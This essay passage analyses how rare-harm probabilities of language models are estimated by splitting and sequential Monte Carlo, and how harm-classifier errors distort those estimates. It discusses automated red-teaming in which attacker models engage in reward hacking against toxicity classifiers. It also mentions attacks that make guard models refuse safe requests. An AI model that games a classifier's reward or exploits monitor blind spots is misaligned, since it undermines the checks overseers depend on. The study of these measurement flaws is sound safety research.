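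A stricter threshold removes only the false positives that a classifier is unsure about. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that they tend to be overconfident. A harmless text can therefore score close to 1 and pass even a very high level.

*A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI* (2020) searched directly for the texts that score highest on a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative with 85% accuracy. Some of these texts were realistic and typical of their class. In others, single words misled the classifier, which confidently labeled phrases like "not that good" as positive because they contain "good".

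### Confident scores for nonsense

Classifiers can also be confident about meaningless text. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes a procedure that removes words from a valid input one at a time until only a meaningless fragment remains. The models tested often stayed highly confident in their original answer. The paper attributes this mainly to training that does not teach models to estimate their uncertainty accurately.

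*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) used nine transformations that destroy a text's meaning. BERT-family models mostly classified the altered texts as if they still made sense, although simple changes to training made them reject such input. The tasks were recognising paraphrases, judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so the findings show only that a harm classifier could fail in the same way.

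*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies attacks that make guard models for images and text reject safe requests, so there are probably many adversarial strings that harm classifiers wrongly flag. Like the token sequences that Kwa and colleagues found, these strings affect a probability estimate only if the language model has a realistic chance of writing them.

### What a correct sampler collects

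On average over many runs, a correct sampler produces texts above the final level in proportion to their probability under the reference distribution, regardless of how far they exceed the level. A meaningless string's score of 0.9999 gives it no advantage over a crime story that only just reaches the level.

The numbers in the rest of this argument are invented or calculated for illustration. A token's improbability in nats is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a token of 15 nats has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. An adversarial string of twenty such tokens has a probability of e⁻³⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹³⁰. Even if the classifier wrongly gave high scores to 10⁶⁰ such strings, their total probability would be about 10⁻⁷⁰, which is negligible compared with the 10⁻⁸ probability of true harm. In the running example, about 2,000 harmless texts reach the final level, and the expected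 number of adversarial strings among them is about 10⁻⁶¹.

This conclusion depends more on the surprisal per token than on the number of strings. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of twenty tokens. If every one of them had a surprisal of 15 nats per token and were a false positive, their total probability would be about 10⁻³⁰. At 12 nats per token, 10⁶⁰ false positives would have a total probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴, but all 10¹⁰⁰ strings together could reach 6 × 10⁻⁵. The argument would then hold only if the classifier gave low scores to most nonsense strings.

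The length of the improbable text also matters. If a particular token has a log-probability of −15 nats at every position, the chance that it appears somewhere in a 100-token answer is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. If that token alone could raise any text above the final level, answers containing it would outnumber all other false positives in the example by 30 to one. For two particular tokens in a row, each this improbable, the chance is about 10⁻¹¹. A correct run may therefore collect fluent text with one odd word, but it will practically never collect long strings of improbable tokens, and when odd text is this improbable, most false positives in the batch are fluent.

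If the final level is so high that only adversarial strings score above it, a correct run with a survival fraction of one tenth would need about 70 rounds and give an estimate of about 10⁻⁷⁰. If a run instead ends after six rounds with an estimate of 10⁻⁶ and its samples are full of such strings, the sampler is faulty.

### How improbable strings get into a batch

The classifier misjudges an adversarial string whatever its source. But a better classifier would not fix a sampler that collects strings it should almost never draw. Three faults can make a sampler collect such strings.

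The most serious error is to ignore the language model's probabilities when altering copies of a text. If the sampler replaces random tokens and keeps every change that leaves the score above the level, it treats all strings above the level as equally likely. Ignoring the effect on later tokens, the correct rule accepts a change from a token with a surprisal of 2 nats to one with 15 nats with probability e⁻¹³, or about two in a million. Regenerating the end of a text with the language model avoids this error.

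Raising the temperature is a subtler fault, because the batch then no longer follows the model's distribution at its ordinary settings. Temperature controls how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. A higher value makes unlikely tokens more common, which may help a sampler explore.

The next table compares these faults for strings of twenty tokens. It assumes 10⁶⁰ adversarial strings, each with a surprisal of 15 nats per token. Fluent text has a surprisal of 3 nats per token, which corresponds to about 10²⁶ equally likely fluent strings, and one in a million of these is a false positive. As a simplification, a temperature T raises the probability of each whole string to the power 1/T.

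| Sampler | Probability of one adversarial string relative to one fluent string | Adversarial strings per fluent false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶⁵ |
| Temperature 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁵³ | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Temperature 3 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 2 × 10⁵ |
| Ignores the model's probabilities | 1 | 9 × 10³⁹ |

A sampler that ignores the model's probabilities would find almost only nonsense. At temperature 2, strings this improbable are still absent, although more probable oddities, such as misspellings or sudden changes of language, would become more frequent. At temperature 3, adversarial strings make up most of the batch.

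The remaining fault is omitting the weights that some methods require. These methods deliberately sample from an altered distribution and weight each text by its probability under the reference distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. An adversarial string may legitimately appear in such a batch, because its tiny weight keeps it from affecting the estimate. It is an error only if the analyst counts the texts without their weights.

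A sampler can be incorrect even when its samples are fluent. For example, if it omits the length correction |x| / |x′|, every text in the batch can be readable while long texts are too common. Checking fluency can reveal improbable strings but not this error in the distribution of lengths.

### When loops and gibberish are probable

Strange text can be probable. Once a model has repeated a sentence several times, it tends to predict another repetition, so continuing the loop barely lowers the probability of the text. If each further token has a probability of 0.9999, another 10,000 tokens reduce that probability by a factor of only 2.7. The probability of a long loop is then close to the probability of entering it.

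Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often models produce extremely repetitive or extremely long answers. Their method, RARETRAP, applies subset simulation to prompts. It works as follows:

1. Draw 200 numbers from a standard normal distribution.
2. Use a fixed random map to turn them into 40 points in the embedding space of a small language model, called the surrogate. Every token in the surrogate's vocabulary has a location in this space.
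3. Choose the token nearest to each point and join the 40 tokens into a prompt.
4. Send the prompt to the model under test and score its answer.
5. Run the usual rounds of splitting on batches of 1,000 prompts, altering the survivors' underlying numbers instead of their text.

One score is the length of the answer, with a final level of 20,000 tokens in most runs. The other is a repetition score, 1 − D₂ × D₃ × D₄, where Dₙ is the share of distinct sequences among all sequences of n consecutive tokens in the answer. Its final level is 0.99, which an answer reaches if, for example, only 21% of its sequences of two, three and four tokens are distinct.

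These experiments targeted repetition and length and did not use a harm classifier to guide the search, so a looping answer with a high repetition score is a correct result, not a classifier error. RARETRAP is relevant because it measures how common degenerate text can be.

The estimated probability of a highly repetitive answer ranged from 0.006 for Qwen3-14B to 1 for Phi-4-reasoning across ten open-weight models, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate. The lowest estimate in the main experiments was 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, when Qwen3-14B served as its own surrogate. Eshra and colleagues compared four of their estimates with plain sampling, and in each case the average of five runs lay within the 95% confidence interval. They make no claim about accuracy at much smaller probabilities, and they warn that tied scores can bias the estimates.

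Their tests with longer limits support the idea that a breakdown is likely to continue once it starts. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached 20,000 tokens with an estimated probability of 0.16, and 100,000 tokens with a probability of 0.115. However, the models with public weights always chose their most probable next token, so they could not leave a loop by chance. Loops may be less common in models that sample their tokens randomly.

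A harm classifier could well misclassify some of this text as harmful. In one harmless answer, GPT-OSS-20B responded to a sexual word in a garbled prompt by repeating for about 2,000 tokens that its policy forbids sexual content involving minors, and then refused. Suppose a classifier put one in a thousand of Qwen3-14B's repetitive answers above its final level. At a probability of 0.006 for repetitive answers, the misclassified ones would contribute 6 × 10⁻⁶ to the false-positive mass, which is 600 times the probability of true harm in the running example.

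The prompts are as strange as the answers. They mix characters from several writing systems and contain no clear request. Among ordinary user messages, any one of them would have negligible probability, as an adversarial string would, but such prompts make up almost all of RARETRAP's reference distribution. The sampler accepts changes to the underlying numbers according to their normal distribution, so the strange prompts in its final batch do not indicate a fault.

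The estimates depend on this choice of distribution. Eshra and colleagues stress that the estimates do not measure how often the behaviour occurs in actual use. When Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct replaced Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimated probability of repetition for Qwen3.8-27B fell from 0.05 to 0.0009, because the two surrogates produce different distributions of prompts.

They also tested the length of answers from two commercial models. GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens with an estimated probability of 0.013. In nearly all of these runs, its hidden reasoning used up the token limit, so the user received no text. A harm classifier that reads only the visible answer would have had nothing to score.

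Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an estimated probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ of reaching 20,000 tokens at high reasoning effort. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. This share fell to about 30% by the fourth level as the run selected for longer answers, because prompts that passed the filter were more likely to produce them.

The filter may have misclassified these prompts as harmful requests, or it may have blocked them as a precaution because they were unreadable. Either way, using its decisions to define harm would have given an estimate of about 0.73 under this reference distribution, before any resampling.

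## How repeated resampling spreads an early scoring error

A correct sampler collects texts in proportion to their probability only on average over many runs. A single run has a limited batch, and nearly all the texts in its last batch descend from a few of those it drew at the start. If the classifier scores a text too low in an early round, the run may lose a lineage (all the descendants of one initial text) that would have led to harmful text. Copies of texts that score too high then take its place.

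### How one family fills the batch

The numbers in this example are invented so that the final result matches the running example. A run starts with 1,000 texts and keeps the highest-scoring tenth in each round. One text in 100 is a crime story that the classifier scores too high. One in 2,000 is a calm technical explanation that a different ending could turn into usable instructions for causing harm. All of the model's harmful text arises this way. The classifier gives these explanations low scores until the dangerous ending appears.

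The table shows how many texts of each kind a batch of 1,000 would contain, on average, if it followed the reference distribution above each level.

| Probability of reaching the level | Crime stories | Technical explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻³ | 800 | 0.2 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 950 | 0.5 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 990 | 2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 991 | 9 |

The crime stories grow from 1% of the batch to 99%, and all of them descend from about ten initial texts. The sampler is working correctly, because crime stories make up almost all of the probability above the final level.

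The explanations become rarer at first, then more common. At the third level, a batch contains an average of 0.1 explanations. Since the number in each batch is a whole number, at most one run in ten has any explanations at that point.

Alteration could in principle bring the explanations back, because regenerating a text from its first token is a fresh draw from the model. If texts are 100 tokens long and each copy goes through ten attempted changes, a round includes about 10,000 attempts, of which about 100 start from the first token. A fresh text has a 10⁻⁶ chance of being an explanation that scores above the third level, so these attempts would restore the explanations about once in 10,000 rounds. Regenerating from a later token helps only if the crime stories and the explanations share an opening.

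Lineages die out by chance even when the classifier makes no mistakes. With 100 survivors per round, two texts in the next batch have the same parent with probability 1/100. If a copy's score after alteration is independent of its parent's score, then after five rounds two texts share an initial ancestor with probability 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, the same as in a batch of about 20 equally large lineages. In practice, copies tend to score much like their parents, so a few lineages fill most of the batch sooner.

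### Right on average, too low in most runs

Even without the losses in the middle rounds, many runs would start with no technical explanations. A batch of 1,000 texts contains 0.5 on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 61%. Those runs find only false positives unless alteration produces a technical explanation.

The other runs overestimate, which compensates for this. If everything after the initial draw went as expected, the estimated probability of harmful text above the final level would depend only on how many explanations the run happened to start with.

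| Explanations in the initial batch | Share of runs | Estimate divided by true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 2 |
| 2 | 8% | 4 |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 6 or more |

The estimates average to the true value over all runs, although no single run gives that value. With the losses in the middle rounds, at least nine runs in ten would estimate zero, and the rest would average at least ten times the true value.

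An analyst cannot tell from the overall estimate which kind of run has occurred, because losing all the harmful texts lowers it by less than 1%. The usual error bar does not help either. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) gives the standard formula for the relative variance that one round adds, (1 − P)/(nP) × (1 + γ), where P is the surviving fraction, n is the batch size and γ measures how strongly the altered copies of one survivor resemble each other. The analyst estimates all of these from the texts in the batch, so a missing lineage does not affect the result.

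A larger batch makes the loss less likely. With 20,000 initial texts, a run starts with ten explanations on average and almost never with none. At the third level, however, the average is only two, and about 14% of runs would have none even if the texts were independent.

### Breitung's counterexamples

Engineers know this problem from Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, who constructed examples in which the score leads subset simulation away from the main failure region. In one of them, a system depends on two independent standard normal quantities, x and y. It fails if x exceeds 4 or y exceeds 5, which makes failure through x about 110 times as probable as failure through y. The score is the smaller of two safety margins:

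- The margin for x is 0.85 − 0.1x up to x = 3.5, and 4 − x beyond that.
- The margin for y is 2.3 − y up to y = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1y beyond that.

Both margins reach zero exactly where the system fails, so the score defines failure correctly. But the margin for x shrinks slowly until just before failure, while the margin for y shrinks quickly at first. About one sample in a hundred has a margin of 0.27 or less, which requires y above 2.33 or x above 3.73. Only 0.9% of these samples are on the x side, which is the main route to failure. With a batch of 500 and 50 survivors, an average of about 0.5 survivors at this level are on that route, the same as in the example in the technical explanations.

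Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran subset simulation on this problem 100 times with that batch size, and 77 of the runs never reached the most probable part of the failure region. The 100 estimates averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, reasonably close to the reference value of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ from 100 million plain samples. But the individual estimates formed two separate clusters, with almost none near the reference value. If the 77 runs returned about 3 × 10⁻⁷, the probability of failure through y, the other 23 must have averaged about 10⁻⁴, about three times the reference value.

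Breitung also argues that two scores with the same failure boundary can give different results. In one example, a system fails if one quantity exceeds 5 or another falls below −4. With linear margins, subset simulation finds the correct probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Breitung reports an estimate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ after replacing the second margin with an S-shaped curve that crosses zero at the same point.

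The formula as printed should not have this effect. The curve never rises above 0.5, so it is almost always the smaller margin and guides the search towards the correct region. The problem appears if the curve is ten times as high. The curve is then nearly flat over ordinary values, and on average only 0.6 of the first 50 survivors are on the main route. A harm classifier that reports the highest of several category scores could misdirect splitting in the same way if one category's score stayed flat until a text was almost harmful.

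A third example has four equally probable failure regions. Of 50 runs, nine found all four, 29 found three, 11 found two and one found a single region. Breitung expects this to make the estimate too low, even after combining several runs, but the missing regions alone don't imply that. By symmetry, the fraction of samples that survives each level is the same in every region, so a run that has lost two regions can still estimate the total correctly, but its final batch misrepresents where failures occur. For text, the equivalent error is a wrong proportion of harmful texts among the final-level samples.

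Breitung concludes that engineers should use subset simulation only where another method can confirm the result, because its output does not show when the search has gone the wrong way. A larger batch would help in all of these examples, but the user cannot tell when one is needed.

Several replies try to keep more routes open:

- Kinnear and DiazDelaO's branching method divides the input space into regions as it goes and continues separately in each. It keeps the best samples of every region instead of the best overall.
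- *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) fits an approximation to the score, region by region. On the example with x and y, it gets 3.16 × 10⁻⁵ after 480 evaluations of the score.
- Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, borrow a technique from evolutionary algorithms that maintains samples around several local peaks of the score at once. They report that it consistently avoids the failures of existing methods on several such problems.

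These methods work on numerical inputs. A version for text might sort the batch by topic and keep the highest-scoring tenth from each. This would stop the crime stories from crowding out the technical explanations, if the initial batch contained an explanation and the sorting put it in a separate group. It would not reduce the false-positive mass, because the crime stories would still reach the final level.

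### The ideal level function

The ideal level function would be the probability that a text will end in harm, given what has been written so far. Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018), in *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities*, call the corresponding function for random processes the committor and note that it is the optimal score but is unknown in practice.

Suppose two openings have reached the same length. One is full of profanity and has a classifier score of 0.4, but only a 10⁻⁹ probability of ending in harm. The other is a calm paragraph about chemistry with a score of 0.01 and a 10⁻⁴ probability of ending in harm. Copying in proportion to the classifier's score produces 40 copies of the profane opening for every copy of the calm one, whereas using the ideal score would produce 100,000 copies of the calm opening for every copy of the profane one.

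A poor guiding score does not bias the estimate if the run checks separately at the end whether the event occurred. Bréhier and Lelièvre state that their adaptive version of splitting is unbiased for any score, if every path that ends in the event also passes the final level and the run stops after finitely many rounds. They suggest running the algorithm with two different scores and checking whether the confidence intervals overlap. This test is useful, but if both scores come from classifiers that underrate calm, dangerous text, the intervals could overlap even though both estimates are too low.

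They also describe how an obvious choice of score can fail completely. Suppose the event is that a quantity is above a threshold at a fixed end time, and the score is the quantity's current value. The algorithm ranks each path by the highest score it has reached so far. All the paths may exceed the threshold at some point and then fall back before the end, in which case the estimate is zero even though the event is possible. A harm score would rise and fall in the same way over a text that opens with abuse and ends with an apology.

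### Scores on unfinished text

This matters most for methods that resample texts while the model is still writing them, such as the one by Liu and colleagues. Developers usually train harm classifiers on complete messages, and a high score for a half-written message means only that the text so far looks harmful. The next table uses invented numbers to compare an angry rant that turns out harmless with a calm set of instructions that turns out harmful.

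| Part written | Rant: classifier score | Rant: chance of harm | Instructions: classifier score | Instructions: chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.30 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 | 10⁻⁵ |
| One half | 0.45 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.002 | 10⁻³ |
| Three quarters | 0.40 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| All | 0.35 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |

The classifier's scores for both complete texts are reasonably accurate. But if the run resamples after one quarter of the text, in proportion to the score at that point, the rant gets 300 times as many copies as the instructions. The instructions then have little chance of surviving until the last lines, where their score rises.

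Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, replace these intermediate scores with twist functions, which estimate the final score from an unfinished text. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

1. Let the language model add one token to each unfinished text in the batch.
2. Give each text a weight equal to its new twist value divided by its previous one.
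3. Resample the texts in proportion to their weights.
4. Repeat until the last token, where the actual final score replaces the twist.

The estimate is the product of the average weights from all the steps. Along any one text, the weights multiply to

ψ₁ × (ψ₂ / ψ₁) × … × (φ / ψ_(T−1)) = φ,

where ψₜ is the twist after t tokens, T is the length of the text and φ is its final score. All the twists cancel, so errors in them make the estimate noisier without biasing it.

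The best twist for an unfinished text is the average of φ over the model's possible completions. If φ is 1 for texts that reach the final level and 0 for others, this average is the probability that the completed text will reach that level. Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the best twist by raising the twist on the openings of texts with high final scores and lowering it on openings that the current twists favour.

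They tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories. The target was a story that a toxicity classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. With learned twists, resampling eventually gave tight upper and lower bounds on the log probability of such a story. Using the twists to choose the tokens as well took orders of magnitude fewer samples, and resampling then made no further difference.

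The upper bound can help detect lost lineages, because a large gap between it and the lower bound suggests that the sampler may be missing part of the target. Calculating the upper bound requires one exact sample from the target distribution, which the algorithm carries through every round of resampling. If the target has a probability of 10⁻⁸, finding that sample by plain sampling takes about a hundred million texts.

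In a related experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared their training method with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using two measures of mismatch between each method's stories and the target distribution (lower is better). PPO scored better on the measure that mainly penalises stories that are unlikely under the target (0.98 against 1.11). The other measure mainly penalises failing to produce some kinds of target story, and their method did better on it (1.07 against 1.32). The classifier defined the target in both cases, so neither measure shows whether the stories were really toxic.

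The twists reproduce the classifier's errors because they predict its final score. In the crime-story example, a crime story has a 10⁻⁴ chance of reaching the final level and a technical explanation has a 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ chance, so a perfect twist would favour the crime story by a factor of more than five. If the twist also guided the choice of tokens, the number of explanations in each batch of 1,000 would stay at about nine rather than fall to 0.1, but the final batch would still contain 991 crime stories.

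Learning the twist is difficult when the event is rare because, as Fan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foresight*, ordinary simulations contain almost no successes to learn from. They study physical systems whose motion is equally probable forwards and backwards in time, so they can start at the rare outcome, let the system relax and reverse the resulting trajectory to get exact examples of how the outcome arises. A language model writes from left to right and lacks this symmetry, so the method cannot be applied to it directly.

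### Saturated scores and ties

A level function can also give different texts the same score. Most classifiers compute a number called a logit, which can take any value, and convert it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). A logit of 5 becomes 0.993 and a logit of 10 becomes 0.99995. The usual 32-bit number format rounds the probability to exactly 1 once the logit is above about 17. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, this happens above about 6.

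Using logits restores the differences that rounding removed. Zhao and colleagues, for example, set their toxicity threshold on a logit. Without rounding, however, logits and probabilities select the same texts. Training also does little to rank texts that the classifier already labels with high confidence. Under the standard training loss, raising a harmful example's logit from 10 to 20 reduces the loss by less than 0.00005. Differences between such high logits may therefore reflect length or wording more than severity.

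Many tied scores can also bias the estimate. Suppose a third of the batch scores exactly 1.0, and the algorithm keeps a tenth of the batch, chosen at random from these texts. If it records a surviving fraction of 0.1, the estimate is 3.3 times too low, because a third of the batch reached the level. Once the whole batch scores 1.0, each further round would divide the estimate by ten but choose survivors at random, so harmful texts would have no advantage over false positives.

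Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not correct for such ties. Bréhier and Lelièvre's algorithm corrects for them by discarding every sample that shares the lowest score and recording the fraction that actually remains. If all the samples have the same score, none remain to copy and the run must stop.

Even with correct counting, a coarse score can produce poor estimates. A judge that grades harmfulness from 1 to 5 allows only four steps between its lowest and highest grades. Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁸ in four equal steps requires a probability of 1% at each step. With independent samples, the relative standard error is then about 63% for a batch of 1,000 and 14% for a batch of 20,000. But the steps are unlikely to be equal. If only one in 100,000 texts with a grade of at least 3 also reaches grade 4, a batch of 1,000 such texts has a 99% chance of containing none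 that do, which makes the estimated probability zero.

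## Experiments in which a search was rewarded by a harm classifier

*Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng, August 2026) comes close to splitting on a harm score. It trains twist functions, which Zhao and colleagues introduced to estimate a final score from unfinished text. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as aiming at progressively higher classifier scores, much as splitting moves from level to level. It also says the method was evaluated mainly by the error of the estimated probability.

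That error cannot reveal false positives, because the estimated quantity is the probability of a high score. Training could also reinforce the classifier's mistakes. If crime stories make up most of the high-scoring texts at one stage, the sampler learns to write crime stories for the next.

### Weighted ensembles of unfinished text

The same four researchers and Gustavo Didier also tested a method that needs no training. The weighted ensemble of Liu and colleagues generates every token with the original model and works as follows:

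1. Start N texts, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every text to the next checkpoint.
3. Sort the unfinished texts into bins, for example by classifier score.
4. Give each occupied bin about the same number of copies. Draw them from the bin's texts in proportion to weight, and divide the bin's total weight equally among them.
5. Repeat until the texts are complete, then add up the weights of those that score above the threshold.

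For example, if two texts with a combined weight of 0.0002 are the only ones in the highest bin, the method might replace them with 1,000 copies that weigh 2 × 10⁻⁷ each. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, but a poor choice makes it noisy.

Liu and colleagues tried several choices on a small model that writes children's stories, scored by a classifier called ToxiGuardrail. The table shows results for one prompt, in which a girl tries to open an old cabinet. Efficiency is the number of plain samples needed to match the accuracy of one sample from the weighted ensemble.

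| How the method chose the bins | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one run | Finished stories above the threshold | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier score | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 97.3% | 0.38 |
| At random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| Model's internal states (layer 4), then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 76.7% | 2.16 |
| Model's internal states (layer 3 and last layer), then score | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ | 53.8% | 2.02 |

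When guided only by the classifier's score, the method did worse than plain sampling, even though nearly all of its finished stories scored above the threshold. Grouping the early openings by the model's internal states and switching to the score later made the method about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the scores of short openings were uninformative.

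Their variance formula shows why this matters. At each checkpoint, resampling a bin adds a variance of

W² × V / n,

where W is the bin's total weight, n is the number of copies it receives and V is the variance, among the texts in the bin, of their true chance of ending above the threshold. Suppose a bin holds half of the total weight and receives 1,000 copies. One text in a thousand in it has a 10% chance of ending above the threshold, and the others have none. The bin should contribute 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the estimate, but the standard deviation from this one step is also 5 × 10⁻⁵.

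Uninformative bins can be worse than none. If 1% of the weight goes into a separate bin that is no more promising than the rest, that bin still receives half the copies. By another of their formulas, this nearly doubles the checkpoint's contribution to the variance.

The table's reference value, 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, comes from 13 stories in 1,048,576 plain samples. Its relative standard error is therefore about 28%, so the small difference between the last two rows means little.

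The reference and the estimates also use the same classifier, so every figure in the table would stay the same if 12 of the 13 stories were harmless. Even a good classifier could make such errors, since wrongly flagging one harmless story in 100,000 would account for about ten of the 13.

Classifier errors matter less when harm is more common. Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers to requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful prompts with its own evaluator. Each run used 1,024 samples, and the reference estimate used 10,000. The last column below is an illustrative calculation of the share of high-scoring answers that would be false positives if the evaluator wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 2,000.

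| Type of request | Probability by plain sampling | Error with score only | Error with internal states, then score | Possible share of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 32% | 14% | 2% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 46% | 16% | 1% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 61% | 26% | 20% |

At a harm probability of 10⁻⁸, the same evaluator would produce about 50,000 false positives for every harmful answer. Good results on events that happen once in 40 or 400 answers are therefore weak evidence that the classifier can be trusted on much rarer ones.

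In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) work with somewhat rarer events. They create unsafe versions of the target model, which produce harmful answers more often, and weight the samples to correct for the change. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴, and their estimates match those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This agreement supports the sampling method, but the comparison would reveal a judge's mistakes only if a more reliable judge scored the plain samples.

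### Changing the threshold after the run

A stored sample is more useful if researchers can apply a better definition of harm to it later. Liu and colleagues prove that the weighted texts from one run give unbiased estimates for any other fixed event. They tested this by aiming their method and twisted sequential Monte Carlo at stories with a score of at least 5, then reusing the same stories to make estimates for lower thresholds. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, developed by Zhao and colleagues, learns to generate texts that meet the original threshold.

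| Threshold | Plain sampling | Weighted ensemble, score only | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.72 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4.5 | 6.58 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.95 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.53 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.18 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.65 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 2.89 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.30 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ |

At a threshold of 3, the trained sampler's estimate was 61% too low because the sampler had learned to avoid most stories that scored between 3 and 5. The weighted ensemble's estimate was 14% too high. A sampler trained to produce texts that a classifier flags would similarly tend to avoid harmful texts that the classifier had missed. Removing false positives is easier because it only makes the event smaller, and the sampler has already covered the texts that remain.

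The weighted ensemble keeps some low-scoring texts, so it could in principle also correct for missed harm, but the correction would be very noisy for rare harm. In the running example, whose numbers are invented, missed harm has a total probability of 10⁻⁹, and low-scoring bins contain almost all of the probability. A few thousand texts from those bins would almost certainly include no missed harm.

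### Prompts that earned a high reward without causing harm

Older evidence comes from automated red-teaming, in which one language model learns to write prompts that make another misbehave. The first model is usually trained with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that receive a high reward. The reward often comes from a classifier.

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) searched for prompts that would make a model state falsehoods. When they used a classifier trained on CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, the search led to prompts that were neither true nor false. Such a classifier has no category for text that makes no factual claim, so its score for that text can be arbitrary.

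Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, found a similar problem with toxicity. They trained GPT-2, a small early model, to write prompts that would draw toxic answers from other models. For a prompt x, the reward was

R(x) = s(x)^(1/β) × p(x)^(1/γ),

where s(x) is the typical toxicity score of the answers (a geometric mean, estimated from five answers) and p(x) is the prompt's probability under a reference language model. They set β to 0.1 and γ to 1, which makes the reward p(x) × s(x)¹⁰. The training method, called a GFlowNet, aims to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to this reward instead of seeking the single best prompt.

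This reward works much like splitting. The tenth power acts as a soft threshold. A score of 0.9 multiplies a prompt's reference probability by 0.35, a score of 0.5 by 0.001 and a score of 0.1 by 10⁻¹⁰. Among prompts with similar scores, a perfectly trained attacker would therefore produce the more probable ones more often, as a correct splitting run does.

In one experiment against Llama-2-7b-chat, the toxicity score came from a RoBERTa-based hate-speech classifier. Lee and colleagues report that this classifier gave high rewards to prompts that did not draw toxic answers. Of their four examples, three ask for help hurting invented groups such as "the Shawters", and the fourth asks for a video about Nazis. The model refused all four, but the RoBERTa classifier gave toxicity scores of 0.90, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.72, while Llama-Guard gave 0.01, 0.02, 0.00 and 0.01.

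The hate-speech classifier scores the prompt and the answer together, and the refusals repeat some of the violent words in the requests. The classifier may have reacted to those words, much as the systems in *HateCheck* flagged quotations of hate, but four examples are not enough to establish this. They also don't show how many of the attacker's prompts were false positives.

Lee and colleagues call the problem reward hacking, meaning that a policy earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. They also saw it with two other training methods, and report that switching to Llama-Guard reduced it. However, for models with safety training, they also used Llama-Guard to determine which prompts counted as successes in the main results. Based on its classifications, 85% of the final attacker's prompts got a toxic answer from Gemma-2b-it. This figure would include any classifier errors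 that the attacker had learned to exploit. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier limits their method's performance.

### Evidence that the scores can be right

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) report more favourable results in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. Their method rewards an attacker for novel prompts as well as toxic answers. They found that toxicity scores correlated across classifiers and checked 3,000 responses per method with GPT-4.

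Checking the texts that a search has selected is much more informative than testing the classifier on ordinary text. If half of 3,000 independent selected texts were truly toxic, the sample would give that proportion to within about two percentage points. But GPT-4 can also make mistakes, and classifiers can agree because they share an error. For example, several classifiers could give high scores to refusals that repeat a slur.

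The two results need not conflict, because a classifier's precision is lower when the target model rarely produces toxic text. Lee and colleagues kept the RoBERTa classifier for GPT-2 and Dolly-v2-7b, which produced toxic answers more readily, and used Llama-Guard for the models with safety training. A classifier that finds failures well in an unsafe model may therefore be useless for a safer one. This matters for estimates of very rare harm because they concern the safest models.

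### How reinforcement learning differs from splitting

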